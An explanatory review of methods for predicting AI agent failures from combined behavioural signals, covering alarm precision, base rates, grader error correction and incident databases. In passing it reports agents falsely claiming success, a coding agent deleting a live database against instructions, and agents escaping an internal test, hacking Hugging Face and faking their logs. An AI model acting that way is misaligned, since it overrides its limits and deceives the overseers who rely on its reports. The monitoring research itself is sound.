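# Predicting AI failures from combined behavioural signals: design and validation

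## What it means to predict an AI failure from several signals

Predicting failure in an AI agent means estimating from its observable behaviour whether it is about to go wrong. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. The record of its work includes signals such as the commands it ran, the errors that came back, the amount of text it produced and any doubts it wrote down. No single one of these signals is enough to tell whether the task will fail. Researchers therefore combine several into one score, raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and check the alarms against what then happened.

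*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An agent on a phone company's support desk had to restore a customer's picture messaging. It diagnosed the fault and refilled the customer's data allowance. Then it called a tool that was not available to it and began repeating repairs, while the phone's network mode stayed on 2G. At step 20 it transferred the customer with the problem unsolved. The paper's monitor, which updates an estimate of failure risk after every step, had raised an alarm at step 13. A second attempt at the same task began with the same diagnosis and refill, but this time the agent checked the network mode, switched it to 4G/5G and got the messages working. The monitor's risk score stayed low during the recovery.

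### The parts of a warning

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the record of a run its trajectory and argues that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, an agent may misread an instruction in its first step and show nothing unusual until it gets stuck in a loop much later.

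A signal is something observable about a system's behaviour, recorded before the outcome is known. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) defines some simple signals, such as the tool-error rate, which is the share of tool results in a run that are errors. To measure repetition, software reduces each action to a short signature and looks for repeated signatures. The agent's own words can also be signals. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and searched its written reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "try again". In one run that scored zero, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", then reported the task done.

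A failure mode is a specific way of going wrong, defined precisely enough that an observer can say whether it occurred. "The customer's picture messages still do not send" is a failure mode, but "the agent is unreliable" is too vague to be one. The outcome label records whether the failure occurred, and it must be assigned independently of the signals. On benchmarks, a program usually assigns it by checking the final state of the computer or database. Elsewhere, the label may come from a grader, which is a model or program that decides from a transcript whether a failure occurred. The agent's own report is a poor substitute. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success.

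A bundle is a fixed set of signals with a rule that combines them into one score. The signals need to be fixed before anyone sees the outcomes, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any set look predictive.

The idea of predicting failure from several signals comes from hospital wards, where the signals can be combined by simple addition. Hours of abnormal vital signs commonly precede a cardiac arrest or a death, and ward staff were missing them, according to the studies behind *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*. In 1997 Morgan, Williams and Wright published the first early warning score in Britain. *Monitoring Vital Signs* describes how it gave 0 to 3 points to each of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. A heart rate of 111 to 129 beats a minute, for example, earned 2 points. The score was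 meant to prompt a closer look at the patient, not to predict the outcome. The Royal College of Physicians' version, set out in *The National Early Warning Score* (NEWS), adds oxygen saturation as a sixth sign. Under the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response and 7 or more for an urgent or emergency one. A single sign that scores 3 also calls for an urgent review on the ward, whatever the total. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested five points-based scores on 1.5 million hospitalisations and found that NEWS was best at identifying the patients at risk of death or intensive care.

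### Detecting a failure and predicting one

A score predicts a failure if it uses only the record so far and the failure has not yet happened, whereas a score that uses the finished record detects a failure that has already happened. Prediction and detection are easy to confuse because they use the same signals and often the same software. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence by when it exists. Before a run, only the plan and the agent's declared tools and permissions are available. A growing part of the record is available during the run, and the full record is available afterwards.

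Depending on the task, it can matter a great deal when in a run the signals are measured. Predictors are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher failure score than a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined deep-research tasks, in which an agent searches for many steps before it answers. Agents' stated confidence at the end of a run separated failures from successes with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no measure exceeded 0.60, and combining measures did not close the gap. This seems to be partly because agents switch from one line of search to another, so doubt at the midpoint may concern a line that the answer no longer depends on.

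A detector can have high recall and still alert too late for an operator to do much. Huang and colleagues tested a standard statistical anomaly detector that alerted on every failed run in three of their four benchmarks, but on average with only 4 to 8% of the run left. Lead time, which is how long before the failure the alarm goes off, should therefore be reported alongside the number of failures caught. It differs from the warning horizon, which is how far ahead the score has to predict. In the phone-support case, the monitor estimated a 0.965 probability of failure within three further steps, but the run ended seven steps later. The forecast was wrong about the timing, but the earlier alarm made it a better warning.

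*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the first error tends to come early in a run and that accuracy does not recover after it. A company that tracks only final success won't notice such a run until it has failed, because no intermediate step looks abnormal on its own.

### Three questions that need different tests

Predicting an AI failure from several signals can mean predicting whether a single run will fail. Testing this involves scoring runs that were not used to build the bundle of signals, then comparing the alarms with the outcome labels run by run.

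Another kind of prediction estimates how often a model will fail after release, without identifying which conversations will go wrong. Developers can estimate this rate before release, for instance by deployment simulation (replaying past user conversations with the unreleased model), and then check the forecast against the rate later observed. An accurate rate implies very little about whether a forecaster can tell which runs will fail. If 2% of runs fail and a forecaster assigns every run a risk of 2%, the forecast rate is exactly right, but the AUROC is 0.5 because no run ranks above any other. Conversely, if an alarm ranks runs well and predicts the right number of failures, doubling every risk it assigns (assuming they are all small) preserves the ranking but makes the predicted number twice what it should be.

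Testing whether a change made failures rarer requires counting failures on similar tasks with and without the change. Counting signals takes less work, but they are an unreliable surrogate (a measure used in place of the outcome) because a change can reduce the signals without reducing failures.

Hospital early warning scores offer a precedent for judging a predictor's accuracy separately from whether using it improves outcomes, a distinction made in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015). A 2021 Cochrane review, summarised in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, concluded that warning scores and the rapid-response systems attached to them may make little or no difference to hospital deaths.

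### Measuring an alarm

The desktop-task results of Kumar and colleagues illustrate the remaining terms. Their agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the failure occurs, was about 20%. At one setting, the alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs, so its recall, the share of failures that the alarm catches, was 42%. It also went off in 19 of the 290 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are followed by a failure, was 30 out of 49, or 61%.

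AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores. It is less suited to judging alarms because it averages over thresholds, including ones no operator would choose. AUROC can also be high merely because a score identifies hard tasks. Within-task AUROC removes this effect by comparing failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found that within-task AUROC was close to 0.5 early in runs. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely predicted probabilities or rates match the frequencies later observed. When a calibrated score assigns runs a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 of them fail.

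An alarm's precision depends strongly on the base rate of failure. If 200 of 10,000 runs fail, an alarm with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 120 of the failures and 980 of the successful runs, so its precision is about 11%.

| | Run fails | Run succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |
| No alarm | 80 | 8,820 | 8,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The alarm catches 120 failures and raises 980 false alarms, so about 11% of alarms are right. The general formula is:

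precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Successful runs outnumber failed ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Even an alarm that caught all 200 failures would be right only 17% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct at 60% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.2%. Likewise, the desktop-task alarm's precision would drop from 61% to about 12% if its recall and false-alarm rate carried over unchanged to a setting where 2% of runs fail.

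An alarm that is right 11% of the time may still be worth having. Checking the 1,100 flagged runs finds 120 failures, while checking 1,100 runs at random would find about 22. Whether that gain justifies the checking depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed failure does. Romero-Brufau and colleagues, whose patients deteriorate at about the same 2% rate per day, accept a precision below 50% when the check is brief and the event severe. But they use two sample scores to show that choosing the one with the higher AUROC can be a mistake. One had an AUROC of 0.93 and, at 85% recall, a precision of about 11%, which meant 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The other had an AUROC of only 0.88, but at 70% recall its precision was 30%, which meant six calls a day, a load that a ward could manage more easily.

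Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. In the example, an alarm that never goes off is correct on about 98% of runs, while the useful alarm is correct on about 89%.

### Why one signal is rarely enough

Most signals can also appear when an agent is working correctly. For example, an agent that formats table cells one at a time has to repeat its actions. Kumar and colleagues tried a rule that detected loops from repeated sequences of actions, but it raised false alarms on this kind of work and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence. Written doubt has the same problem, since phrases such as "not working" appeared in 83% of failed runs but also in 45% of successful ones.

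The same signal can be linked to failure in opposite directions on different tasks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), failing runs tended to have longer transcripts than successful ones on airline-service tasks (AUROC 0.740) but slightly shorter ones on retail tasks (0.456). An alarm for long transcripts would therefore perform reasonably well on the airline tasks and slightly worse than chance on the retail tasks.

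The more basic reason to combine signals is that different failures leave different traces. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) planted known faults in real agent runs and tracked the agents' step-by-step behaviour with a statistical monitor. Depending on the collection of runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases where the agent had received the wrong document. On one collection, an AI judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted context, whereas the monitor caught every corrupted-context case. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for three kinds of faulty tool response. Measures of how probable the text was and measures of the agent's next action reacted to different faults, and no single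 measure captured all three.

Combining signals does raise scores, though not always by much. In hospital data, *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration* reports an AUROC of 0.742 for a model that combines vital signs, laboratory results and heart monitoring, against 0.627 for heart rate alone. For the desktop agent, eight signals together scored 0.828 on finished runs, against 0.802 for a count of the text produced, a small gain that could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for combining signals comes from alarms during the run. When both alarms were calibrated to keep false alarms under 10%, the eight signals caught 41% of failures and the text count caught 34%. However, *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* found that a hospital trigger based on single signs outperformed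 the national points score, partly because it went off sooner.

Some failures produce no warning signals for a bundle to combine. The desktop alarm caught none of the five failures on media-player and document tasks, where runs tended to end quickly and with a confident claim of success. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style. Kumar and colleagues found no irregularity in the agent's behaviour that distinguished this run from a successful one, and they conclude that catching such errors requires checking the plan's content.

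## Defining the failure and recording when it happens

A prediction that "the system will fail" is too vague to test. A testable definition specifies the failure mode, the unit for counting failures, the moment the failure begins (its onset) and how far ahead the score must predict it (the warning horizon). For the phone-support agent that left picture messages broken, each run might count as at most one failure, the failure would begin at the last step, and the score would have to predict it up to three steps ahead.

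The choice of unit can greatly change the failure count. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) marked every point in a set of failed runs at which an agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. It found 52 such points in 39 runs on retail customer-service tasks, but 295 in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that works with web pages and files. Counting by run gives one failure per failed run in both groups, while counting these points gives Magentic-One about five times as many failures per run. Larger units can make a prediction trivial. If 1% of runs fail, independently of one another, a deployment of 500 runs has a 99% chance of at least one failure, so a warning that the deployment will have a failure is nearly always right but of no use to the operator.

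Onset is harder to define because several points in a failing run could count as the start of the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tracks how an agent's chance of success changes during a coding run. In one 100-step run on the SymPy mathematics library, the decisive step was step 9, the point of no return was step 41 and the first explicit sign of failure came at step 65. An alarm at step 50 would have a lead time of 50 steps if the failure is dated from the end of the run, but it would come nine steps after the point of no return, too late to save the run. In a 40-step run on the Sphinx documentation tool, the agent lost the task only at the last step, with no explicit sign of failure.

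*AgentRx*, by Barke and colleagues, dates a failure to the first error from which the agent does not recover. An earlier dataset, Who&When, had attributed the failure of one Magentic-One run to an error that the agents later got around by handing the work from a web-browsing agent to a file-handling one. *AgentRx* dates the same failure to a later step, where an agent invented a file path. The end of the run is a reasonable date for an alarm meant only to save computing costs, but an alarm meant to rescue the run needs the date of the first unrecovered error.

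The warning horizon determines which steps count as positive cases. If a run fails at step 20, a three-step horizon makes steps 17 to 19 positive, a ten-step horizon makes steps 10 to 19 positive, and an unlimited horizon makes all 19 earlier steps positive. The base rate rises with the horizon, so precision figures for different horizons are not comparable. Huang and colleagues found that an unlimited horizon gave the longest lead time, but the prediction was then that a run would fail eventually rather than soon.

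### Failure modes and their traces

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups ten failure modes by where they show in a run. Loops and premature stops show in the order of the steps, so software can find them without interpreting any text. Invalid tool calls and failed executions usually produce error messages. Reasoning failures, such as ignoring an instruction or relying on the wrong context, may show only in the meaning of what the agent wrote.

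Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by hand, from three models working on files, spreadsheets and databases, and found four recurring failure patterns. Some agents guessed how a database was organised, so their queries had no inspection before them. Others replaced a missing item with a plausible substitute. Every tool call in such a run can succeed, so finding the error requires comparing the item requested with the item used. Agents also used irrelevant tables planted in the data. In the most conspicuous pattern, execution broke down into malformed tool calls and endlessly repeating text, and a very long response was a typical sign.

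The most noticeable failures may not be the most common. Barke and colleagues categorised each of 170 failed runs by its first unrecoverable error. In 52 runs, or about 31%, the agent misread what a tool had returned, a mistake that may not trigger an error message. Only one run was categorised as a malformed tool call. The mix also varied by setting. Incomplete requests from users accounted for a third of the failures on retail tasks and none of those in Magentic-One, where safety or access blocks accounted for a fifth. The retail runs came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the categories are more likely than the percentages to hold for current agents.

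These categories can be precise enough for annotators to apply consistently. Three annotators separately labelled 30 runs, and their agreement averaged 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checklist of yes/no questions helped separate similar cases, such as an agent that departs from a correct plan and one that makes the wrong plan.

### Where outcome labels come from

| Source | Cost | Delay | What it misses |
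|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test of the end state | Very low once someone has written the test | Seconds | Harmful steps on the way to a correct result |
| Grader with frozen instructions | One or more model calls per run | Minutes | Failures it does not recognise, run after run |
| Human review | Roughly 20 minutes per run | Days or weeks | Rare failures, because reviewers see few runs |
| User reports | Low | Hours to months | Failures that users do not notice or report |
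| Incident records | Editorial work on each record | Days to years | Most failures that never become public, and all successes |

Automatic tests are the best source of failure labels where they exist. But *AgentAtlas* (2026) points out that an agent can reach a correct end state by an unsafe path, so the test has to match the failure mode. Many tasks also have no single correct answer to test for. Huo and colleagues add that an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time with nothing changed, so a label describes one run, not the task.

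A grader can label open-ended work cheaply. Its instructions and underlying model need to stay fixed, because a change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. A fixed grader can still be inaccurate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader in live use on agents that handle transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns.

Human review is slow. Barke and colleagues needed 62.5 hours to identify the step and cause of each failure in their 170 runs. Deciding only whether a run failed should take less time. But if 2% of runs fail, finding 200 failures means reading about 10,000 runs, which would take over 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each. It is therefore more practical to use human labels to check labels from a faster source.

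User reports are easy to collect, but they only capture failures that the user notices. A user who believes an agent's false claim of success won't report the failure.

### What incident reporting had yielded by 2026

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor averaged more than 300 a month. The OECD groups news stories and includes hazards as well as incidents, so the gap between the two counts reflects collection methods more than how often AI fails.

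Few of these records concern agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those describe criminals using AI. Some entries describe incidents from years earlier. Atherton went back through local coverage in Kosovo, which produced a large cluster of entries, and warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often incidents happen.

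*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a failure predictor needs. It reduces 602 candidate reports to 487 records from 2022 to 2026 and codes how each event came about. In 92 records the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused actual harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. But 92 cases, spread over many systems, are too few to fit a bundle of signals for any one failure mode.

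The cases are also a skewed sample. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest publishers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm enters a database only if someone recognises it as an AI failure and reports it, and that biases multiply from stage to stage. A chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably is not. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers incidents involving children, expects slow harms such as growing dependency to be under-counted. Its coders reached an agreement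 of only 0.67 on failure modes, below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. News reports seem to give coders less information than complete transcripts do, although the agreement measures in the two studies may not be directly comparable.

Incident databases contain no successful runs, which is a more basic problem than their size. Without successful runs, nobody can calculate a base rate or a false-alarm rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) converts counts of self-driving-car incidents into rates by dividing them by miles driven, which California records. For agents, the equivalent denominator would be the number of runs, which incident databases do not include.

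Mandatory reporting had added little information about AI failures by late 2026. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four reportable categories require actual harm and that a report needs little more than a date and a short summary. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A California official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had let in. About 700 agents took part, so the hack could be recorded as one failure or about 700, depending on whether the unit is the incident or the agent.

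Reports that do reach California are closed to public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 (Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The European Union sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026), but a deadline helps only if someone sees the incident. Developers of models with downloadable weights have difficulty seeing what happens when other people run them (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026). For now, incident records are more useful for deciding which failure modes to define than for labelling runs.

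### Circular validation

A score can appear to predict failure merely because its signals and the failure labels come from the same text. Suppose an agent writes "not working" in 40% of its failed runs and 40% of its successful ones, and a grader marks as failures exactly the runs that contain the phrase. A signal that detects the phrase then has an AUROC of 1 against the grader's labels and 0.5 against the true outcomes.

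The circle is tighter when a signal defines the failure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes agents that "melt down" in long tasks, and dates the meltdown by the entropy of recent tool calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero when every call goes to one tool, and it rises as the agent spreads its calls more evenly over several. The meltdown starts when entropy has risen sharply and passed a threshold. Any bundle that includes a measure of tool variety will predict this event partly because the event is itself defined by tool variety. The definition also misses some cases that fit the paper's own description of a meltdown, which includes looping over the same tool calls. An agent stuck on a single tool has an entropy of zero, so it would never qualify. Entropy may still be a good signal, but testing that requires failures recorded in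 another way.

If the signals and the grader use the same log, false entries could mislead both, even when the grader is careful. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The safest labels use evidence that the signals do not, such as the final state of a database. Where only a transcript exists, an evaluator can hide the agent's reasoning from the grader and ask people who have seen neither the score nor the grader's verdicts to label a random sample. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports no agreement statistic because its second reviewer could see the existing labels.

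### Correcting for grader error

Even an independent grader makes mistakes, and when failures are rare, small error rates badly distort the count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fail, and a grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. It flags 90 failures and 99 good runs, 189 in all. The reported failure rate is 1.89%, almost twice the true rate of 1%, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

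If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the grader's recall, f the share of good runs it wrongly flags, and p the share of all runs it flags. Flags come either from failures or from good runs, so:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives:

θ = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, (0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. The estimator requires a grader that is better than chance, meaning s is greater than f.

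In practice an evaluator has to estimate s and f from runs that people have also labelled. With the reported rate fixed at 1.89%, modest errors in those estimates have very unequal effects:

| Assumed recall | Assumed share of good runs wrongly flagged | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.13% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.90% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.55% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.44% |
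| 90% | 2.0% | −0.13% |

A half-point error in f changes the estimate by more than half, while a ten-point error in recall hardly matters here. Whenever f exceeds the reported rate, the estimate is negative and therefore meaningless, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists among the method's limitations. Suppose people check 500 good runs and find that the grader wrongly flagged five. The 95% interval for f runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 1.7%. Estimating f to within 0.2 points would take roughly 9,500 good runs.

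A correction should therefore carry this uncertainty into the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that does this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses simulation, redrawing both the data and the grader's error rates 10,000 times. Its grader, GPT-5.4, judged whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar, and was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. That accuracy is respectable when similar pairs are common, but a grader with the same error rates, used to detect a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, would flag about 4% of runs, and nearly four in five of those flags would be wrong.

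Low recall causes a different problem. As s approaches f, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which makes the estimate unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For a grader as weak as the one in *Catching One in Five*, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29 to 56%, even if the grader never flags a good case. In one part of that study the grader flagged nothing, and no correction can help there because zero divided by any recall is still zero.

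The formula also relies on the grader having the same error rates on the unchecked runs as on the checked ones. That is doubtful if the mix of failure modes changes, since a grader may catch nearly every loop but miss most misread tool results. Its errors may also differ before and after a change to the agent.

The correction fixes the failure rate but doesn't change the individual labels. In the worked example, anyone testing a run-by-run alarm would still have 99 good runs labelled as failures. People could remove those errors by checking all 189 flagged runs, which would take about 63 hours at 20 minutes each, but the ten missed failures would remain among the 9,811 unflagged runs.

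## Choosing signals that can be seen before the failure

After defining the failure and its onset, an evaluator chooses which signals to watch. Researchers have found many differences between failed and successful runs, often by studying finished runs, but a warning can only use signals that exist while the agent is still working. The main signals fall into eight families, some of which count tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

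| Family | How to compute it | Access needed | Why it might precede a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Count steps, tokens or tool calls so far | Action log or usage counts | An agent without a solution keeps trying |
| Repetition | Measure how much of the run repeats earlier actions | Action log | The agent is not adapting to its results |
| Tool errors and blocked access | Count error messages, refusals and failed logins | Tool results | The agent lacks something the task requires |
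| Announced changes of approach | Search for phrases such as "try a different approach" | Written reasoning | The previous approach did not work |
| Stated confidence | Ask the agent for a number from 0 to 100 | Control of the agent's instructions, or an extra model call | The agent may notice a problem before it affects the result |
| Token probabilities | Measure how probable the model's own text was | Probabilities for each token, which closed models often withhold | Improbable text may be a guess |
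| Agreement between attempts | Run the task several times and compare the answers | Several finished runs | If the answers differ, some of them are probably wrong |
| Internal activations | Apply a small classifier to numbers inside the model | The model's weights or the servers that run it | The model's internal state may reflect problems that its text does not |

### Signals from the agent's actions

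Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found gaps of 12.6% to 82.5% across three coding agents and two benchmarks. But total length can't serve as a warning, because nobody knows it until the run ends. At step 20, every run still going has taken 20 steps. The extra length may also result from the failure, since an agent that cannot finish may continue until it reaches the step limit. A monitor has to use something available earlier, such as the number of tokens per step or whether a run has outlasted most successful runs of its kind.

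The link between length and failure also depends on which runs are compared. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), every coding agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. Hard tasks seem to explain part of the first result, because runs on them are longer and fail more often. The study also found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. A monitor could observe the first edit early in a run, but since this result compares agents, an early edit may identify a weak agent rather than a failing run. For example, Claude 3 Opus, an old model that failed on most tasks, edited immediately on every task.

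Repetition is easy to compute once an evaluator defines a loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) defines it as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice in a run, and measures how much of the run such loops cover. If an agent opens, reads and closes a file twice and then runs a search, loops cover six of its seven actions. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) also looks for stretches of a run that are similar but not identical, which can catch an agent that keeps editing and testing without making progress. *Diagnosing with Insights* adds the condition that the repeated steps make no observable progress. This would avoid flagging an agent that has to format table cells one by one, but checking it requires a model that can compare the purpose and result of each step.

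Tool errors are a limited signal of failure because agents can often recover from them. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, gave twelve models 1,106 tasks that had faulty tools but could still be solved. The faults included timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting sources. After the first failed call, the models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, and a model's tendency to retry was only weakly related to its accuracy. Agents that had failed regained roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults once the researchers told them what was wrong with the tools, so most of these failures came from misdiagnosing the error. This suggests counting only errors that persist after the agent has responded to them.

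### Signals of doubt

Announced changes of approach are easy to find in an agent's reasoning. *Last Step Matters* searched for them with 24 text patterns, which found 76% of the changes in 200 hand-annotated runs and almost never flagged a step without a change. But changing approach is a normal part of searching for an answer. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, one model changed approach 10.6 times per run on hard questions and 3.2 times on easy ones, so the count partly measures difficulty.

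A more specific warning sign is an agent announcing a change and then not making it. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in failed runs on general-assistant tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites earlier work on coding agents in which mismatches between thought and action affected only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps but correlated strongly with failure. Detecting these mismatches requires comparing the meaning of the agent's text with its next action, which a phrase search cannot do.

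Token probabilities measure doubt without asking the agent anything. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i before writing it. Less probable text has a higher perplexity. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Another common measure is entropy, which is calculated from the model's probabilities for the next token, using the formula given earlier for tool calls.

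Whether high perplexity predicts failure depends on the model. Perplexity averaged over whole BrowseComp runs had an AUROC of 0.67 for Qwen3.5-27B but 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose failed runs tended to have lower perplexity than its successful ones. Token probabilities also miss some errors entirely. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* found that a false value returned by a tool stood out only if the correct value already appeared in the agent's context.

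Agreement between attempts can be measured without access to the model's internals, but too late to warn about a run in progress. Suppose eight attempts at a question produce one answer six times and two other answers once each. The diversity, or share of distinct answers, is 3 out of 8. All eight attempts receive this score, so it can't identify which of them failed. It also takes eight times as much compute as one attempt. *Last Step Matters* tested ten measures of this kind with two models. The measures did worse overall than asking the agent for its confidence at the end of a run, although one of them did better on a set of expert-level exam questions.

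### Signals from inside the model

Activations are the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output, and a probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict something. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, recorded the activations at one layer of the model at the end of each action and trained a separate probe for each round of a run:

probability of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

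Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from runs with known outcomes, and b is a constant. The researchers tested three small models in a crafting game and on a simulated shopping site, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. Behavioural signals, such as error messages and the amount of text, were barely better than chance in the first round and became useful around the third or fourth, when over a third of the runs had already ended. The probes were informative from the first round in most combinations, and adding the behavioural signals to them did not improve the predictions.

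A probe used this early may be detecting hard tasks rather than failing runs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reads activations before the model writes anything. At that point, every attempt at the same task with the same instructions has essentially the same activations, so the probe can only predict which tasks are hard. Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks that the probes had not been trained on, so the probes could not have relied on memorised tasks, but they could still have relied on general signs of difficulty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that a probe can also score well by picking up the length of the text or the form of the answer. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found that early probes performed close to chance when it compared attempts at the same task.

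### Doubt in deep-research agents

*Last Step Matters*, published in August 2026, tested how early in a run signs of doubt become useful. The researchers gave five models, ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, 646 questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese-language counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, for a total of about 26,000 runs. The models could search the web and read pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls per run. A grader compared their final answers with the known ones.

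At each step, the agent stated its confidence and the researchers computed four measures from its token probabilities. They then took the runs of at least 11 steps, cut each one off at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and measured how well each signal up to that point predicted the outcome. Stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85, and no combination of model and benchmark fell below 0.74. Halfway through the run, however, no signal averaged above 0.60, and even at 90% all of them were below 0.70.

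An AUROC of 0.60 is too low for a useful alarm here. Halfway through a run, an alarm for any confidence below 80 would have caught 62% of failures with a precision of 68%, but flagging every run would have given a precision of 62%. At the last step, the same alarm would have had a precision of 95% but would have caught only 46% of failures.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the five signals combined, but none beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Using the lowest confidence stated so far, instead of the latest, raised the AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62. But all five signals measure the model's uncertainty, so these results are weak evidence against combining signals from different families.

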